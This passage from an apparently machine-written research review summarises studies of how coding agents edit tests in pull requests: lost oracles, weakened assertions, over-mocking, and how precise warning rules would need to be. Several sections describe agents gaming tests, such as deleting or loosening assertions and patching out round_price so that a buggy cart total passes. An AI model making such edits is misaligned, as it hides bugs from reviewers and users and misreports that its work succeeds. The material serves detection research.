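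### Pairing tests across a pull request

Milanese and colleagues compared each project immediately before and after the merge. GitHub also records a base commit, the project's state when somebody opened the pull request. Comparing the merged code with that older state would wrongly attribute to the pull request any test edits that other people had merged in the meantime. A tool that issues warnings has to avoid the same mistake.

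The researchers used Hamster to find the test methods in each version and paired them by signature, using RefactoringMiner to find renamed or moved tests. Unpaired tests count as added or deleted, and paired tests count as modified if their text differs in more than comments and blank lines.

For each modified test, they recorded whether it had lost any assertions, counting a rewritten assertion, as noted earlier, as one removal and one addition. They also recorded whether the test had lost its oracle altogether. Let a be the number of assertions in the test's own body, let v be the number of calls that verify how the program used a mock, and let e be 1 if the test's annotation names an expected exception and 0 otherwise. A test loses its oracle if

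a + v + e > 0 before the pull request, and a + v + e = 0 after it.

In a Java version of the cart test, deleting the only assertion would count as a lost oracle, but loosening or tightening it would not. Neither measure would detect an added skip marker, because the assertion would still be there.

Both measures apply only to test methods. In about 16% of the pull requests that changed test code, the only test-code changes were outside test and setup methods, in places such as fields, imports and helpers. If a test class stores its expected total in a field, an agent could change the total there and neither measure would detect the edit.

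### How often checks disappear

The two groups removed assertions at almost the same rate:

| | With agents | No agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Modified test methods | 57,858 | 336,752 |
| Removed or rewrote an assertion (typical project) | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| Added or rewrote an assertion (typical project) | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Lost the oracle (all modified methods) | 0.79% (458) | 0.49% (1,658) |

The figures for a typical project come from a statistical model that adjusts for the size of the edit and compares the two groups within each project, since some projects use agents much more than others. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all the pull requests, the two groups changed test code about equally often (60.1% with agents and 59.4% without). Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. Their earlier study,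 *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), pooled its projects and found little difference in test smells (signs of poor test design). That result may partly reflect which projects use agents.

The 14% includes assertions that changed because somebody renamed a variable, corrected an expected value or made the check stricter, so it doesn't measure how often tests were weakened.

Lost oracles are a more direct sign of weakening, but the raw totals and the model give opposite results when comparing agents with people. In the raw totals, agents lose oracles at 1.6 times the rate of people. For a typical project, the model gives an odds ratio of 0.008, so the odds of losing an oracle are 125 times lower with an agent. Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion from the odds ratio because the losses are concentrated in a few projects and pull requests.

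The two results can both be right. Suppose people lose one oracle in each of 100 projects, while agents lose none in 99 of them and 400 in the last. Agents then do better in the typical project but lose four times as many oracles overall, so no single ratio can describe both results.

The odds ratio varies widely across the real projects, with an estimated standard deviation of 6.29 on the log scale. In a project one standard deviation above the average, the ratio would be 0.008 × e^6.29, or about 4, so agents would lose oracles more often than people. Under the model, 22% of projects have a ratio above 1. Seven projects had fairly clear evidence that agents lost oracles more often, and none had similar evidence that people did. The 95% interval for the typical ratio (0.001 to 0.056) is probably too narrow because the model leaves out differences between pull requests, which it could not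 estimate.

Some of the 2,116 lost oracles may be harmless. If a developer moves a test's only assertion into a helper, as in the `check_total` example, the test loses its oracle by this definition but is as strict as before. Milanese and colleagues did not check how many losses were of this kind. A structural diff that follows calls to helpers could identify them, and the 2,116 losses are few enough to check by hand. Because the definition can count harmless changes and misses tests whose assertions were weakened but not removed, the true rate of weakening could be higher or lower than 0.79%.

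Agents also deleted tests less often than people did. In a typical project, among pull requests that changed both the program and its tests, 4.6% of those with agents deleted a test unconnected to the changed code, compared with 7.2% of those without. For tests that called the changed code, the figures were 3.7% and 4.6%. Milanese and colleagues suggest that many of these deletions were unavoidable because the tested method no longer existed. A rule for removed tests could give a milder message when the patch also deletes the method that the test called.

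### What the sample leaves out

The data cover only merged pull requests. If a reviewer noticed a missing assertion and had the agent restore it, or rejected the patch, the loss does not appear in the totals. The agents' first drafts may therefore have weakened tests at higher rates.

Agent traces also don't reliably show who wrote the code. A developer can commit an agent's work under their own name, which puts it in the human group. A trace also doesn't show how much of the pull request the agent wrote. Milanese and colleagues point out that these errors could bias the comparison in either direction, because hidden agent use may be more common in certain projects or for certain tasks. Developers may also give agents different work than they do themselves, such as new features that need new tests, and the model does not adjust for the type of task.

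Most of the projects are small and young, with medians of 3 GitHub stars and 3 people opening pull requests. Nearly all the agent work came from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code, and all of it predates May 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

The data also don't show why agents changed tests. An agent may have deleted an assertion to silence a failure or because the user had dropped the requirement. The study did not examine whether the deleted assertions had been failing, which would be a useful clue.

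### How many warnings would be right

The 14% figure makes it possible to estimate how many false alarms a simple rule would raise. The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured how many test edits in real projects weaken a test. Let p be the share of modified test methods that are truly weakened, r the share of these that a rule catches, and f the share of the other modified methods that it wrongly flags. The share of warnings that are right, the rule's precision, is

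p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose p is 1%, so 100 of 10,000 modified test methods are weakened. Suppose also that a rule that warns about every removed or rewritten assertion catches 90 of them. The rule also flags about 14% of the 9,900 sound edits, or 1,386, so only 90 of its 1,476 warnings (6%) are correct.

This is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its catch rate and ignoring how rare its target is. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same point about computer intrusions (Erbacher, 2022, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*). The result depends heavily on p. If 5% of the edits weaken a test, 25% of the rule's flags are correct, and if only 0.1% do, less than 1% are.

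Narrower rules raise fewer false alarms but miss more weakened tests:

| Rule | Weakened tests caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any assertion removed or rewritten | 90 | 1,386 | 6% |
| Assertion removed or made looser | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Oracle lost altogether | 27 | 27 | 50% |

The row for looser assertions assumes that the rule pairs old and new assertions, ignores those that became stricter, and wrongly flags 2% of sound edits. Those rates are guesses. The row for lost oracles uses the real data, in which 54 of every 10,000 modified methods lost their oracle, and assumes that half of those oracles were really lost and half were moved into helpers. If so, half of the flags from even the narrowest rule would be wrong, and the rule would miss 73 of the 100 weakened tests.

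Google's experience suggests how precise a warning has to be. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes an early attempt to post warnings from FindBugs, a bug-finding tool for Java, as comments on proposed changes. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in it. Developers must now find at least 90% of a check's comments worth acting on, or Google disables the check until somebody improves it. Google's book chapter on static analysis puts the overall rate of unhelpful warnings just below 5%.

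For 90% of its warnings to be correct in the example, a rule that catches 90 weakened tests could raise at most 10 false alarms among the 9,900 sound edits. None of the rules in the table comes close. Google also counts a technically correct warning as a false positive if the developer doesn't act on it. By this standard, most warnings about a changed requirement would be false positives, since the reviewer would usually just confirm the change. A tool could avoid this by listing such edits in a summary of the patch and warning only about clearer cases.

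When agents modified existing tests, they modified an average of 14 test methods per pull request, although a few very large pull requests probably raise this figure. The broad rule would therefore produce about two warnings for each of these pull requests, nearly all of them wrong. Flagging only lost oracles would produce about one warning for every nine. A project could also send the broad rule's findings to an LLM judge, as *FrogNano* does, and show people only the ones it confirms.

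### Test updates that a code change requires

Many of the false alarms would come from tests that had to change because the program did. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, collected 314 such changes from ten open-source Java projects. For each one, they built a version of the project with the developer's new code and the old tests, which is the same setup as running the original tests on an agent's program.

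In 172 of the 314 cases (55%), at least one old test failed on the developer's own code, and the developer then updated the test. A tool that treated every such failure as evidence of cheating would have been wrong in all 172 cases. The share would be lower among ordinary commits, because Shang and colleagues selected commits whose test changes affected the test results or the coverage (which lines of the program the tests run).

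For example, a developer fixed how jsoup, a library that reads and writes HTML, indents certain elements. Three tests then failed because their expected text still had the old layout, so the developer updated it. In a syntax tree, each of these edits changes a constant inside an assertion, like the change from 19.99 to 20.00 in the cart test.

A fourth test, `unwrap()`, still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output, so it could not detect a change in layout. The developer made it compare the formatted text directly. A structural diff would probably show a call deleted from inside the assertion, which looks like weakening but makes the test stricter. An agent could do the reverse and hide a layout bug by inserting a call that strips line breaks. A rule therefore can't rely on whether code was added or deleted to determine whether an assertion became weaker.

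Shang and colleagues also tested whether agents could make these updates, using seven combinations of agent software and models from early 2026 or before. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all corrected the three failing jsoup tests, but none updated `unwrap()`. Across the benchmark, the average F-score for finding the tests that needed updating was 60% for tests that failed and 36% for tests that still passed but did not properly check the new behaviour.

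This approach was right for the failing tests here because, according to the prompt, the code was already up to date and the tests might not be. If the code were wrong, the same approach would weaken or replace a correct test.

The agents also edited tests that the developers had left alone. When the developer changed only one test, the agents changed between three and four on average, and only 14% of the tests they changed were the right ones. Unnecessary edits like these would add warnings even if none weakened a test.

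Calls to changed code are so common that they are weak evidence that a test needed to change. Shang and colleagues' simplest baseline uses syntax trees to find tests that directly call changed code. Developers had changed only 2% of the tests it found, and it missed a third of the tests they had changed. Excusing an edit because the test calls code changed in the same patch would therefore not be a good way to reduce the warnings.

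Running the old tests on the new program can also miss problems because those tests may never run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that in 65% of the Python ones, no existing test ran any of the changed lines. In these cases, passing the old tests is almost no evidence that the new code works, but the agent also has less reason to weaken those tests because its changes can't make them fail.

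### Reading only the added lines

A much simpler way to study tests in pull requests is to search the lines that a patch adds. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched the added lines of 86,156 test-file patches by five agents for text patterns that match common kinds of assertion, then sorted the patches into eight categories. Patches in the five weak categories contain no assertion, or only checks that a value exists, checks that a condition is true, checks on mock calls, or comparisons with a stored snapshot. Patches in the three strong categories compare values, check for errors, types or contents, or combine several of these.

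The search put 80.2% of the patches in the weak categories, but a patch in these categories can still belong to a test file with strong checks. If an agent renames a variable in a file full of precise assertions, the added lines may contain no assertion, and the patch counts as having no oracle. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this and report new files separately, since every line of a new file is an added line. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

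Even these figures differ greatly from those of Milanese and colleagues, who read whole test methods and found that only 6.4% of the new tests in agents' pull requests had no explicit oracle. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Banik and colleagues covered many languages, used data that ended in July 2025, and counted some files as weak even though they contained assertions. Still, the gap shows how much results on test quality can depend on what researchers count.

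Neither study set out to detect weakened tests, and applying their definitions to the cart test shows what each would miss:

| Edit to the cart test | Added lines only | Old and new test method |
|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `>=` | Strong check | Assertion removed and another added |
| The assertion becomes `assert cart.total()` | Weak check | Assertion removed and another added |
| The only assertion disappears | No assertion | Oracle lost |
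| The assertion moves into a helper at the top of the file | Strong check | Oracle lost |
| A skip marker appears | No assertion | No loss |

A search of added lines misses deletions. It also classes the loosened comparison as a strong check, because the new line still compares two values. Comparing the old and new methods detects the loss, but telling a loosened assertion from a stricter one requires the further rules described earlier.

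When a pull request changed a test file several times, Banik and colleagues joined all of the file's patches and searched the added lines. This method would still count an assertion that the agent added in one commit and deleted in the next. A warning tool should instead compare the final file with the original.

Both studies show that a changed test file is poor evidence that anyone has checked the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that, among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 36% of those in Java and 23% of those in Python. Coverage can't reveal a loosened assertion, though, because the test still runs the same lines.

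### Mocks that leave the assertion in place

A test can also become less demanding while all its assertions stay the same. Suppose the shop's rounding bug is in a function called `round_price`, which `total()` calls for each item. An agent could add one line above the test:

```diff
+@patch("shop.round_price", lambda price: price)
 def test_total(cart):
     assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
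```

While the test runs, `patch` replaces `round_price` with a function that returns the price unchanged. The total is then 19.99, so the test passes, but customers still pay the rounded price. Counting assertions would not detect this edit. The edit hides the bug, but it isn't strictly weakening by the set definition, because a correct program without a function called `round_price` would now fail.

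*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, by Hora and Robbes, shows that new mocks are too common to justify a warning each time, since 36% of agents' test commits added at least one. The difference between agent commits and other commits is smaller within individual projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect. In the 282 projects with fewer agent commits, the difference was negligible.

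Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 commits, 94 of the detections were correct. But the method does not distinguish mocks in new tests from mocks that an agent added to an existing test, and only the latter can weaken a check the project already had. It also does not record what each mock replaces.

The tendency may not hold for every language. Hora and Robbes studied Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in how often new Java tests created mocks, but their estimate was imprecise and they counted only mocks created inside the test method.

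The target of a mock is more informative than its presence. Developers have good reasons to replace a payment service or a database, which can be slow or unavailable during a test, but fewer reasons to replace the function whose result the test is supposed to check. A tree rule could look up the target of each new `patch` call in the project and warn only if an existing test now replaces code that it used to run. In the cart example, the target `shop.round_price` belongs to the shop's own code, so the rule would warn.

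Some projects give agents instructions about mocks, and a rule could enforce these instructions. The instructions for browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, tell agents to use real objects in tests and to mock only the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits that added mocks to this project's tests, and two of those commits did not seem to involve the language model.
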